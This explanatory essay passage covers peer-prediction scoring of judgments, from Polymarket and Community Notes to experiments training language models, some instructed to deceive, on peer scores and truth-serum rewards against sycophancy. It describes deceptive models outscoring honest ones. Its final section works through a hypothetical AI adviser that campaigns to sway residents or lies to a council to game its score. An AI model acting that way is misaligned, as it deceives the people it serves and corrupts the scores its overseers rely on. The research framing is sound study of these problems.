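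In 2021 a court in the Mexican state of Jalisco enforced an arbitration award based on a Kleros ruling about unpaid rent. The case showed that a Kleros decision could have legal force, but not how often the juries are right. A rent dispute also comes with contracts and payment records, which give independent jurors a good reason to reach the same answer, but there may be no comparable evidence in disputes about justice.

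### Polymarket and the suit

Polymarket is a site where people bet on questions such as who will win an election. It settles its markets through UMA, a system in which someone proposes an outcome and others can dispute it. Polymarket's questions are mostly factual, and disputes are rare. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the disputes they examined arose because someone had proposed an outcome too early.

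If people dispute a market twice, holders of UMA's tokens vote on it. Under the rule in UMA's *FAQs*, each vote counts in proportion to the tokens the voter has deposited, and an answer needs the support of 65% of all deposited tokens to win. Anyone who votes for a losing answer or misses the vote forfeits 0.1% of their deposit to the winning voters. The winning answer is correct by definition, and the *FAQs* conclude that voters are "incentivized to vote with the majority".

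*SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction market design, compares this to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges win by picking the contestant that the other judges will pick. The system often works because the truth is the obvious answer for people to coordinate on. But another answer can become the obvious one, especially when a few people hold most of the votes. When the survey appeared, five digital wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide any question.

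The best-known case was Polymarket's question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" In late June 2025, Ukraine's president went to a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt, 404 Media reported. DL News quoted a member of the UMA community who argued that, under the rules, the answer depended on whether the media believed the outfit was a suit, not on whether voters did, and that the media plainly believed it. But UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*.

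Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results of three votes:

| Proposal or dispute | Winning answer | Share for the winning answer | Share for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 25 | No suit yet | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| June 30 | No suit yet | 93.76% | 6.00% |
| July 4 | No suit | 93.25% | 5.44% |

The market settled as "no" on July 8, after $242 million of trading. A 93% majority would be strong evidence if the voters had judged independently and had nothing to gain by agreeing. But anyone who thought it was a suit and expected the others to follow the May ruling would have lost tokens by saying so. The earlier ruling was a legitimate reason to vote no, since bettors need consistent rules, but it was also an easy way to predict how others would vote. We can't tell from the vote shares which voters had considered the question and which had only looked up the precedent.

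The penalty is small, so some voters may care more about their bets. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation in May 2026, as reported by The Defiant, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to live Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result.

On some questions, the vote has contradicted public evidence. In March 2025, Polymarket settled a $7 million market as if Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although Liu and colleagues write that no qualifying agreement yet existed. In June 2026, token holders voted on whether the United States and Iran had agreed to a "permanent peace deal" by June 15. During the vote, more than 99% of voting power backed "yes", according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace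 bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes the deal as an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Polymarket settled the market as "yes", and losing bettors threatened to sue, arguing that powerful token holders had distorted the result (Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*).

A lawsuit reported in July alleges that the process is open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*). UMA now restricts who may propose outcomes, and the company Risk Labs can extend the time for challenging a proposal, according to UMA's current documentation. Liu and colleagues would go further by letting people appeal against a vote to trusted reviewers, who could penalise voters for a wrong result. This safeguard is sensible where the reviewers can establish what happened, but they would only be adding their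 own opinions on a question such as whether a tax is just.

UMA treats opinions differently from facts. When token holders vote on how to run the system, they lose nothing for being in the minority. The stated aim is to let people vote for what they personally think.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, which the social network X uses to add context to misleading posts, tries to separate agreement from partisanship. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's, and X shows a note to all users only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik and colleagues described the method in 2022 in *Birdwatch*, named after an earlier version of the system. It fits a formula to all the ratings:

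predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Raters don't have to state their politics, because the program infers their viewpoints from patterns in the ratings. It then selects notes by their helpfulness, without counting support that a note's political slant explains.

Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes about a wealth tax. 90% of the left and 10% of the right approve of the first note, which is 82% of all raters. 70% of each group approve of the second. A simple vote would favour the first note. If the groups were the same size, however, only 50% of raters would approve of the first note and 70% would approve of the second, so the second counts as more helpful. Like Kong and Schoenebeck's partial solution, this method discounts agreement that can be explained by a signal that takes little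 effort to obtain, but here the program identifies that signal automatically.

X does not pay raters, but under its published rules, contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual status of the notes they rate. Newcomers therefore have some reason to guess what others will think.

The method has done well on medical facts. In a 2024 article in *JAMA*, Allen and colleagues judged 97.5% of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. They could do this because they had medical evidence to compare the notes with. But requiring broad agreement also keeps many accurate notes from appearing. Also in 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied 283 misleading posts about US elections for which volunteers had written accurate notes. For 74% of the posts, X had not shown those notes to all users. Meta still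 announced in January 2025 that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with a similar system.

A note calling the wealth tax unjust would probably divide raters along party lines, so X would not show it. Requiring agreement between opponents also doesn't protect against a mistake that both sides make. If neither party thought about people not yet born, both might rate Dora's note about them as unhelpful, and the program would count that as a rare case of consensus.

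## What happens when AI models are scored against one another?

Researchers can test peer scores more rigorously on AI models than on people because they can ask a model tens of thousands of questions, instruct some models to lie, and train others on the scores to see whether they become more honest. Peer scores might also help people supervise models whose answers they cannot check, which they increasingly have to do. So far, training on peer scores has made some models more truthful, but polling several models has not reliably given better answers than asking one model once.

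### A weak expert predicts stronger models

Peer prediction needs a way to forecast one respondent's answer from another's. Qiu and colleagues use a separate language model for this, which they call the expert. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores. Suppose models A and B have each written a page on the same physics problem.

1. The expert reads the problem, along with B's answers to a few earlier questions.
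2. The researchers calculate the probability that the expert would now produce B's new answer, word for word.
3. They repeat the calculation after also showing the expert A's answers.
4. A's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

If A's answer makes B's ten times as probable, A scores ln 10, or about 2.3. If A's answer misleads the expert and halves the probability of B's, A scores about −0.7. Every model takes a turn in each role, and its final score is its average over all pairings.

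As in Kong and colleagues' thinking hierarchy, the idea is that better reasoners can predict other people's mistakes, but not the reverse. In a talk on the method, Qiu and colleagues illustrated it with the same rolling-circle question. (The question appeared in the 1982 SAT, a US college entrance exam, and even the examiners got it wrong.)

This explanation is incomplete. If an expert's probabilities were perfectly consistent, Bayes' rule implies that A's answer would be exactly as useful for predicting B's as B's would be for predicting A's. Two models scored only against each other would therefore tie. With several models, the one whose answers were most useful for predicting all the others' answers would score highest. Real experts are less consistent, which may break ties in ways the theory does not describe.

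Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest scores if all the models share a prior. They call this assumption unrealistic because developers train models on different data. Their second theorem doesn't need a shared prior. It shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts with representative beliefs. The required number of participants and experts grows as their beliefs diverge.

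### Teaching a model to stop lying

The researchers assembled 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. Every question had a known answer, which they kept out of the scoring and used only to check the results.

The researchers fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. The model has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They then used an expert with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the size, to score answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive. They trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of these answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each, and it regained most of the accuracy it had lost. Training on a model's direct judgments of the answers worked less well, even when that model had 7 billion parameters.

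The same training had little effect on a Llama model that had not been taught to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that peer scores can get a model to report knowledge it already has, but not that they can add to that knowledge.

In another set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model. Direct judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size, presumably because the false answers were convincing. Peer scores identified deception better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

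Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror listening to an informant. A juror who can work out most of the case alone gains little from the testimony. A weaker juror has to rely on it, so honest testimony helps a great deal, false testimony does a great deal of harm, and the gap between their scores widens.

Similar trends appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive. The trends also held when the participants came from three model families, which makes it less likely that the method was merely rewarding answers for resembling the majority's.

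However, weak experts do not always have an advantage. In a separate test of 36 pairings of expert and participant, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. The highest figure came from a larger expert, with 7 billion parameters, scoring a model with 1.5 billion.

### Where the scores stop tracking accuracy

Qiu and colleagues also checked whether models scored higher in the subjects where they were more accurate. A correlation of 1 would mean scores and accuracy rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

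| Field | Correlation between peer score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 0.66 |
| All other fields | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The scores were almost useless for predicting accuracy on humanities questions, and on general knowledge questions higher scores went with lower accuracy. The method failed on the humanities questions even though they also had answer keys, which is a bad sign for political questions.

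Qiu and colleagues report that the method works better for reasoning than for recall, and suggest that models' prior beliefs differ less in scientific subjects. A page of algebra may also give the expert more to follow than a remembered fact, such as the date of a treaty, which reveals little about what other people will remember.

For single answers, the link with correctness was weaker and depended heavily on the expert. The best expert, with half a billion parameters, produced scores that correlated with correctness at 0.19. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. A direct judge of the same size reached 0.24, better than any of the peer-prediction experts. Correlations are always low when one variable only records whether an answer is right or wrong, but the negative correlation is still a problem.

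Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that performs best. This is sensible for physics, but it means the method still depends indirectly on an answer key.

The method can also reward lying if enough models lie. In a test with four copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones. When two or three of the four were deceptive, the deceptive copies scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored higher when half of the copies were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

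Models with unusual insight face the same problem as Dora, the judge who counted people not yet born. Qiu and colleagues acknowledged in their talk that a model has no incentive to report information that no other participant has. They suggest making the group so large and diverse that no model can be sure it is the only one with that information, but they describe this as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution. A larger group would not raise the score of a model that was in fact the only one.

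### The truth serum as a cure for flattery

Language models often change their answers to suit the user, which is called sycophancy. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (August 2026), Serhii Mytsyk, Yiming Zhang and Vikram Krishnamurthy of Cornell University tried to reduce it with the Bayesian truth serum. They had a single model answer the same true-or-false question 64 times and treated each answer as a separate respondent's. The answers varied because language models generate text partly at random.

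Each question came with a statement of the user's opinion. With each answer, the model also predicted what percentage of people would say "true". Without using an answer key, the researchers scored each answer with the truth serum and trained the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones.

To measure sycophancy, they asked 100 new questions with and without the user's opinion and counted how often the answer changed. In their main model, SmolLM3, that rate fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the user stated an opinion and fell by two points when the user didn't.

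They repeated the experiment with four other small models. In a second test, they pressured each model over five turns of conversation and counted the turns before it gave in.

| Model | Change in answer flips, ordinary prompt | Change in answer flips, prompt that also asks for a prediction | Change in turns before giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | −19 points | −19 points | +0.79 |
| Phi-3 | −9 points | −12 points | +1.04 |
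| Llama 3.2 | +1 point | −9 points | +0.28 |
| Qwen3 | +2 points | −3 points | +0.18 |
| Gemma 3 | +3 points | −1 point | +0.62 |

On the first test, Llama, Qwen and Gemma did not change significantly with either prompt. Qwen had less room to improve, since it changed only 10% of its answers to begin with. Phi-3 improved significantly only with the second prompt, and that result came from an earlier version of the model, which the researchers chose by checking its accuracy against the answer key. They went back to an earlier version because, late in training, Phi-3 began giving the same answer to every question, with or without the user's opinion. All five models held out longer in the conversations, three of them significantly, although a model that never changed its answer would also do well on parts of that test.

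It is unclear why the training worked on SmolLM3. A reward based only on the prediction score cut its answer flips by 14 points, even though that score does not depend on which answer the model gives. A reward based only on the information score led the model to give the same answer to everything. The peer truth serum, which requires no predictions, cut flips by 15 points. Witkowski and Parkes's robust Bayesian truth serum has stronger guarantees for small groups, but it produced no significant improvement.

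Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that giving larger rewards for rarer answers is what matters, but they ran each experiment only once. They also found that ordinary training on examples with known answers reduced flips slightly more, with about one eightieth of the computing. The truth serum would be worth the extra computing mainly for questions without known answers.

### Why inverted answers score the same

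Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a dishonest rule shared by all responses cannot raise a group's average information score as the group grows very large. They treat their groups of 64 as an approximation to this case. But one dishonest rule, reversing every answer and adjusting the predictions to match, scores exactly as well as honesty. Suppose 75% of honest responses are "true" and the average prediction for "true" is 65%. "True" then scores ln (0.75 ÷ 0.65), or about 0.14. With the answers and predictions reversed, 75% of responses would be "false" and the average prediction for "false" would be 65%, so "false" would score the same 0.14.

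The information score measures how much an answer reveals about opinion in the group. A reliably inverted answer reveals as much as an honest one, because anyone who knows about the inversion can undo it. Swapping yes and no in this way also leaves peer-prediction scores unchanged.

Training is unlikely to lead to full inversion if the model starts out mostly honest. The model would first have to mix honest and inverted answers, and such a mix scores lower because it conceals information. Its honesty therefore depends on its starting point, not on the reward alone.

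The reward also does not depend on whether the model's beliefs are true. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the reward pushes the model towards the answer its own knowledge best supports. A model that firmly believed a myth would learn to resist users who tried to correct it.

### Polling models that share mistakes

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a crowd of models is more accurate than a single model. It used five open models from three families, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered every yes–no question 25 times, for a total of 125 votes per question. The questions covered general facts, common sense, expert-level academic problems, and events after the models' training data ended.

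If each vote were independent and had a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 125 votes would be right about 99% of the time. If all the votes were always right or wrong together, the majority would be right only 60% of the time.

The models were much closer to the second case. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried a simple majority, two rules based on confidence, a rule that weighted answers by their predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. None reliably did better than a single answer. On the questions about future events, no rule did better than guessing.

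The surprisingly popular rule did especially badly on 35 expert-level questions, where the opposite of its answer would have been right 80% of the time. On the other sets, the opposite answer was right about half the time. An appendix to the same article mentions large gains for the rule on the expert-level questions, but the accuracy figures for the individual models, between 8% and 29%, don't show these gains. The rule works only when a minority answers correctly and predicts that it will be outvoted, and these models seldom included such a minority.

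The models' forecasts of how other models would vote, however, closely matched the actual votes. But their confidence in an answer was only weakly related to whether it was right. This counts against any method that treats accurate predictions about others as a sign of knowledge.

Some of the agreement had nothing to do with knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed the models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each one. There was no right answer, yet agreement between some pairs of models reached 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute this to biases that the models acquired through similar training and design.

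The models also made similar mistakes on real questions. On competition mathematics problems that more than one model got wrong, the models settled on the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Making the models' answers more random did not help much, since it changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that more capable models make more similar errors.

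Each set in these tests had at most 100 questions, too few to rule out modest benefits from voting. On one set of factual questions, a model with 20 billion parameters scored 74% with single answers and 80% by majority vote, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Liu had four language models judge 871 items of code review. Every version of the truth serum that Liu tried was less accurate than a majority vote, by about one percentage point, a statistically significant difference. The pattern was the same on 150 questions from three standard benchmarks.

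The truth serum did improve calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Its calibration error was 21% to 32% lower than the majority vote's. Liu attributes both results to the method pulling extreme judgments towards the middle, which reduces overconfidence but sometimes turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. Liu recommends taking the models' verdict from an ordinary vote and using the truth serum to estimate how far to trust it.

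### Why a reward can work where a vote fails

The successful training experiments started with models whose answers did not reflect all the knowledge they contained. Qiu and colleagues had trained Llama to give deceptive answers, and SmolLM3 was deferring to its users. A reward for informative answers could bring out the knowledge because it was still in the models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked many questions that their models could not answer, including some about the future. A better way of counting votes cannot add knowledge that is missing from all the answers, as the football forecasts also suggested.

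A reward can also tolerate more errors than a vote, which has to settle each question on its own. A reward only has to favour better answers somewhat more often than worse ones, because many of its errors cancel out over thousands of examples if they are random. But if the score consistently favours a shared misconception, more training will reinforce it.

The source of the errors therefore matters as much as how researchers use the scores. Models told to lie can each invent a different falsehood, so whatever several answers have in common is most likely the truth. Honest models with similar training often believe the same falsehood, and their answers then support each other just as true ones would. The advantage of truth can easily disappear, as it did when the 7-billion-parameter expert rewarded deception once half of the models were lying.

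The answer format may also matter. Qiu and colleagues score whole answers, typically 300 to 1,000 words of reasoning, while the polling experiments mostly compare single words. Two models can both say "yes" for bad reasons, but bad reasoning is less likely to help predict a page of good reasoning.

On factual questions, a researcher can test the method on some known answers to find out which of these situations applies. On a question such as whether a wealth tax is just, the models might agree because they all reasoned well or because they all learned from the same websites, and the scores would look the same. The experiments described so far could measure accuracy only on questions with answer keys.

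Denisov-Blanch and colleagues think crowds of models could become more truthful with outside evidence, with members trained on separate data for different goals, or with a checker trained on known answers. They also suggest using models' predictions of one another's answers as a warning. If a model predicts near-unanimous agreement on a question it is likely to get wrong, the system could look up evidence or refer the question to a person.

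### Comparing reports in free text

Early peer-prediction methods could score only fixed choices, such as "yes" or a number of stars. In 2024 Lu and colleagues extended peer prediction to written reviews by scoring each review on how much it helped a language model predict another person's review of the same work. Qiu and colleagues later applied this idea to evaluating language models themselves.

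A review that only paraphrases an article's abstract would help predict other reviews that do the same, so it could score well without any judgment. *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (2024) describes a later method that deals with this by giving the predicting model a synopsis of the article first. A paraphrase then adds nothing to the prediction, so to score well a reviewer has to mention something that other careful readers also noticed. Like Kong and Schoenebeck's conditional measure, this method works only against shortcuts that the researcher has identified.

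*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) uses a simpler test, in which a language model judges whether two texts come from the same source, such as one news story that two systems have summarised. If the model recognises 85% of the matching pairs and rejects 90% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.85 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.75. A model that always answered "same" would score 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

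They tested this on ten translation, summarising and reviewing tasks. For each task, about 30 versions of a model produced the texts. Some were instructed to be faithful to the source, and others to distort it or make little effort. A good method should give two faithful texts a higher score than a faithful text paired with a bad one. On translations and summaries, the same-source score ranked such pairs correctly 70% to 77% of the time, where guessing would get 50%.

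The method was also harder to fool than a model judging the summaries directly. The researchers disguised some summaries by changing the case of letters, adding padding or inserting meaningless markers. The same-source score still ranked 71% to 76% of the pairs correctly. The same language model, when asked which summary was better, was right 54% to 67% of the time with a reference and about 50% without one. In one case, it chose a summary containing an invented conspiracy theory over one written by a person.

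The same-source score was right only 54% of the time on reviews of scientific papers, the task that required the most judgment. Robertson and Koyejo also warn that the method measures information rather than quality. A system could raise its score by adding details from the source, needed or not, though they did not test that strategy. Two essays could clearly discuss the same wealth tax and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is just.

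Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, removes the need for a second model. One version of the method, published in September 2026, works like this:

1. A model answers a question, then answers it again independently.
2. If the two answers do not match, the model loses 1 point.
3. If they do match, the researcher asks it other questions, chosen at random, until one of its answers matches the first.
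4. The model earns the number of extra questions this took, minus 1.

A model that gives the same answer to every question gets a match on the first extra question and earns 0. A model that always answers a given question the same way, but whose answers to different questions are spread evenly over ten possibilities, needs ten extra questions on average to get a match and earns an average of 9. Robertson proves that the average payment measures how much the answers reveal about which question the model was asked. The work is purely theoretical so far.

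This avoids the problem of different models sharing mistakes, but it does so by rewarding one model for being consistent and specific. The model's expected score would be the same if it always swapped "just" for "unjust" and vice versa.

### Rating models against stated values

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to scoring value judgments. It compares models' responses using a "constitution", a list of criteria describing a set of values such as universal kindness, conservatism or deep ecology. Two models respond to an everyday question from Reddit without knowing how they will be assessed. A third model reads the constitution and decides which response fits it better.

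The scoring works as if the models took turns as judge, each handing over to the model whose response it rates highest. A model's score is the share of time it would spend as judge in the long run. Models that the others rate highly therefore have more influence on the ratings, much as Google's original search method gave more weight to links from pages that were themselves well linked.

To check the method, Chang and colleagues applied it to 448 graduate-level science questions with known answers. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the answer key. The resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order as their actual test results. This does not contradict the failures of polling, because ranking models over hundreds of questions is easier than finding the right answer to each one.

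Kindness has no answer key, so the researchers compared the models' ratings with those of human volunteers. On average, a model and a person differed by about as much as two people did. The models' ratings of themselves were less informative. Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score for kindness, although the other models ranked it sixth of eight.

The scores depended heavily on instructions. When Chang and colleagues gave five models different personas, such as a utilitarian or a Taoist, the persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21%. In another experiment, one model took on the personas of 20 historical figures and judged kindness using the same constitution each time. Its interpretation of the constitution varied with the persona, and the personas fell along a line from secular figures, such as Lenin and the physicist Richard Feynman, to religious ones,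 such as Pope Francis.

The weighting assumes that a model whose behaviour fits the constitution is also a better judge of whether other models' behaviour does. Chang and colleagues think this is probably true of kindness but may be false of plain speaking. The science questions support the assumption for scientific knowledge, where a model that answers well is likely to recognise a good answer. With values, however, if every model in a group rated flattery as kindness, the weighting would give the most influence to the models that were best at flattery.

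EigenBench also takes the constitution as given. It can rank the same eight models by universal kindness, conservatism or deep ecology, but the scores cannot show which of those is the best set of values for a model.

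## How would an answer be scored against citizens' later approval?

Delayed endorsement scores a judgment by whether citizens approve of it later. "Approve later" can mean many things, so the designer of such a score must first make four choices.

Say the council in Ana's suburb has enough money either to shorten hospital queues or to make school classes smaller, and an AI system recommends the hospital. The designer has to decide:

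- **who judges:** every resident, only patients and parents, or a panel chosen by lot
- **what they do first:** nothing, read a briefing, spend a weekend hearing both sides, or live with the new hospital wing
- **what they answer:** whether the council chose rightly, whether they would choose the same again, or whether the advice satisfied them
- **when they answer:** after a month, two years or a generation

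Each choice can change the result. Patients may approve of the hospital when parents do not, and someone can be satisfied with the advice but regret the decision. A longer wait shows people more of the consequences, but it also gives unrelated changes, such as a recession or new neighbours, more time to affect their approval. A designer who made these choices after seeing the answers could probably find a combination that gave the AI a high score, so she should publish her choices in advance. In the examples below, 200 randomly chosen residents read a briefing after two years and say whether the council made the right decision.

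### Forecasting approval and earning it

The AI could act as a forecaster, predicting what share of the panel will approve and receiving a proper score for accuracy. Or it could act as an adviser, recommending a plan and scoring higher when more of the panel approves. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, the AI researcher Owain Evans describes an agent similar to the adviser. It takes whichever action people would rate highest after thinking about it at length.

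The two roles create different incentives. If the AI leaves residents alone, 60% of the panel will approve of the hospital, but 75% will if it spends two years telling residents about grateful patients and never mentions crowded classrooms. An adviser paid $1 per percentage point of approval earns $75 with the campaign and $60 without it, for the same advice. The adviser that campaigns would also earn more than an honest rival whose better plan won 70% approval on its merits.

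A forecaster who cannot influence residents gains nothing from higher approval. If it receives the logarithmic score, averaged over panel members, it should predict 60% if 60% will approve, and 75% if somebody else's campaign will raise approval to 75%. It can therefore earn a top score by predicting that misleading publicity will persuade the panel.

### When the forecaster can change the verdict

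A forecaster who can influence residents also has a reason to do so, because lopsided verdicts are easier to predict than close ones.

| What the AI does to opinion | Panel's approval | Adviser's pay | Score for an accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 60% | $60 | −0.67 |
| Campaigns for the hospital | 75% | $75 | −0.56 |
| Campaigns against the hospital | 25% | $25 | −0.56 |

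The adviser wants residents to like the hospital, but the forecaster only wants them to agree with one another, and does just as well by turning them against the hospital as by winning them over.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) finds the same incentive when an organiser scores one person's forecast against another's. If the other person sees the first forecast and learns from it, the first forecaster gains by making them more certain. The incentive weakens as the other person receives more independent information that the first forecaster cannot see. Two years of using the hospital might weaken it by giving residents such information, though less so if they also get their local news from the AI.

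Publishing a forecast may itself change approval. Suppose any published figure moves approval halfway from 60% towards itself. If the AI announces 60%, then 60% approve and it scores −0.67. If it announces 82%, then 71% approve and it scores −0.64. A scoring rule that is proper for a forecaster who can't affect the outcome therefore rewards the AI for a forecast that is predictably 11 points too high.

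The designer can prevent this by keeping forecasts sealed until the panel has voted, but then the council cannot use them to choose a plan. If the council sees the forecasts and picks the plan with the higher one, the AI can raise its score with a different lie. Suppose 60% of the panel would approve of the hospital and only 10% would approve of smaller classes. Honest forecasts lead the council to build the hospital, and the AI scores −0.67. If the AI instead claims that only 5% would approve of the hospital, the council chooses smaller classes. Only 10% of the panel approves, as the AI predicted, and the AI scores −0.33. Nobody can check the false 5%, because the council did not build the hospital.

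Srinivasan and colleagues note that existing markets for guiding decisions require every option to have some chance of being chosen. If the council used one, it would sometimes have to carry out a plan it expected residents to hate.

Even honest forecasts can mislead if the question is loosely worded. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Covid-19 mask mandates. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster might predict more deaths with a mandate while believing that mandates save lives. Similarly, approval might be high where councils build hospitals because councils build them where residents already wanted them. Karger and colleagues would ask what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same.

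### Paying for slow judgments

The research organisation Ought calls a judgment "slow" if it requires time, research or discussion. According to Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, one such judgment could take five hours. At that rate, a panel of 200 would spend 1,000 hours on the hospital decision alone.

A designer can cut the cost by sending only a random fraction *p* of decisions to a panel and multiplying the payment for those by 1/*p*. If a full evaluation would have paid *S*, the average payment is still:

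*p* × (*S* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *S*

With *p* at 1%, only about ten decisions in 1,000 go to a panel, so the panels take 10,000 hours instead of a million. The adviser that would have earned $60 for the hospital now has a 1% chance of earning $6,000. Its incentives are the same on average if it cannot tell in advance which decisions the panel will examine and does not mind the risk. But ten verdicts are weak evidence about which of two advisers is better, so checking so few decisions is less useful for certifying advisers than for giving them incentives.

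The economist Robin Hanson would use random evaluation to pay for verdicts a century or more away. In *Shoulda-Listened Futures*, he proposes that writers who feel neglected pay for a chance that future historians will assess their work. A writer's $10, invested at 3% above inflation, grows to about $190 in a century. If the historians assess one work in a hundred, they have about $19,000 to spend on each. Until then, people can bet on what the historians will say about a work, with bets counting only if the historians assess it. The betting price gives the writer an immediate estimate of the verdict.

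Hanson's historians would divide a fixed total of attention among the works, according to how much each should have received, so they could not give every work top marks. He suggests that they apply the values of their own time instead of trying to reconstruct ours. In *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, which applies a similar scheme to academics' reputations, he recommends starting with a trial in which several teams of historians rank works from past centuries and the organisers compare the rankings. Hanson mainly has scholarship in mind, but historians could divide credit among policy recommendations in the same way. Their verdict would then replace that of the citizens who lived with the policies.

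Ought tried to obtain slow judgments with less human effort by collecting many quick judgments and fewer slow ones, then training models to predict the slow ones. For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), more than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments on two kinds of question. Some were estimation problems, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Others asked whether a politician's statement was true. For the questions about politicians, people gave a probability within 30 seconds and could revise it after several minutes of online research.

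The best model predicted people's slow judgments of political statements with an average squared error of 0.123, compared with 0.137 for always guessing 50%. When the researchers hid 97% of the slow judgments during training, the lowest error rose only to 0.127. This is encouraging for relying mostly on quick judgments, but both errors are only slightly better than guessing, and Evans and colleagues warn that their data have serious limitations. People's slow judgments did not differ much from their quick ones. One of the best models ignored the question's wording and pooled other people's answers to it, so it could not have handled a question that nobody had answered.

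Modern language models could make much better use of the wording, but both tasks were about facts. The researchers also asked people how useful they found machine-learning papers for their own research, which is closer to a value judgment, but too few volunteers answered. An adviser trained to score well on a model of the panel might also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, so the designer would still need random checks by real panels.

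### Other forecasters in place of the verdict

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, which lets an organiser pay forecasters without waiting for a verdict. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two teams that cannot communicate, and pays each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. Both teams could forecast how the residents' panel will judge the hospital in two years, and the organiser could pay them this week.

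The experiment that Lehmann found promising tested this idea with 1,284 participants. In June 2021, they gave a central estimate and a range for quantities such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices at the end of the month. One group tried to match a panel of 17 superforecasters. The table shows median errors on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

| Group | Error of central estimate | Error over whole range |
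|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two incentives worked equally well for central estimates, but scoring against real outcomes worked significantly better over the whole range. The superforecasters were themselves competing for prizes based on the real outcomes.

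A second study scored forecasters without using real outcomes. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies and combinations of policies would affect US deaths from Covid-19. Forecasters earned more the closer their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

The accuracy of the ranking is harder to judge. Karger and colleagues report that later research supported parts of it, such as the low position of contact tracing. But several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had considered the most effective single policy. The forecasters' median prediction of total deaths, assuming no new policy, was 280,000 for 2020, when the official count was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and the count had reached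 317,000 by late September. These errors show that a group of excellent forecasters can be far too optimistic together, though they do not show that the ranking was wrong.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters could also agree without researching the question, as in other forms of peer prediction. Their remedy is to include at least one person whom everyone expects to research it properly, since the others then have to do the same to match her forecast. In an anonymous survey after the Covid-19 study, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes had not.

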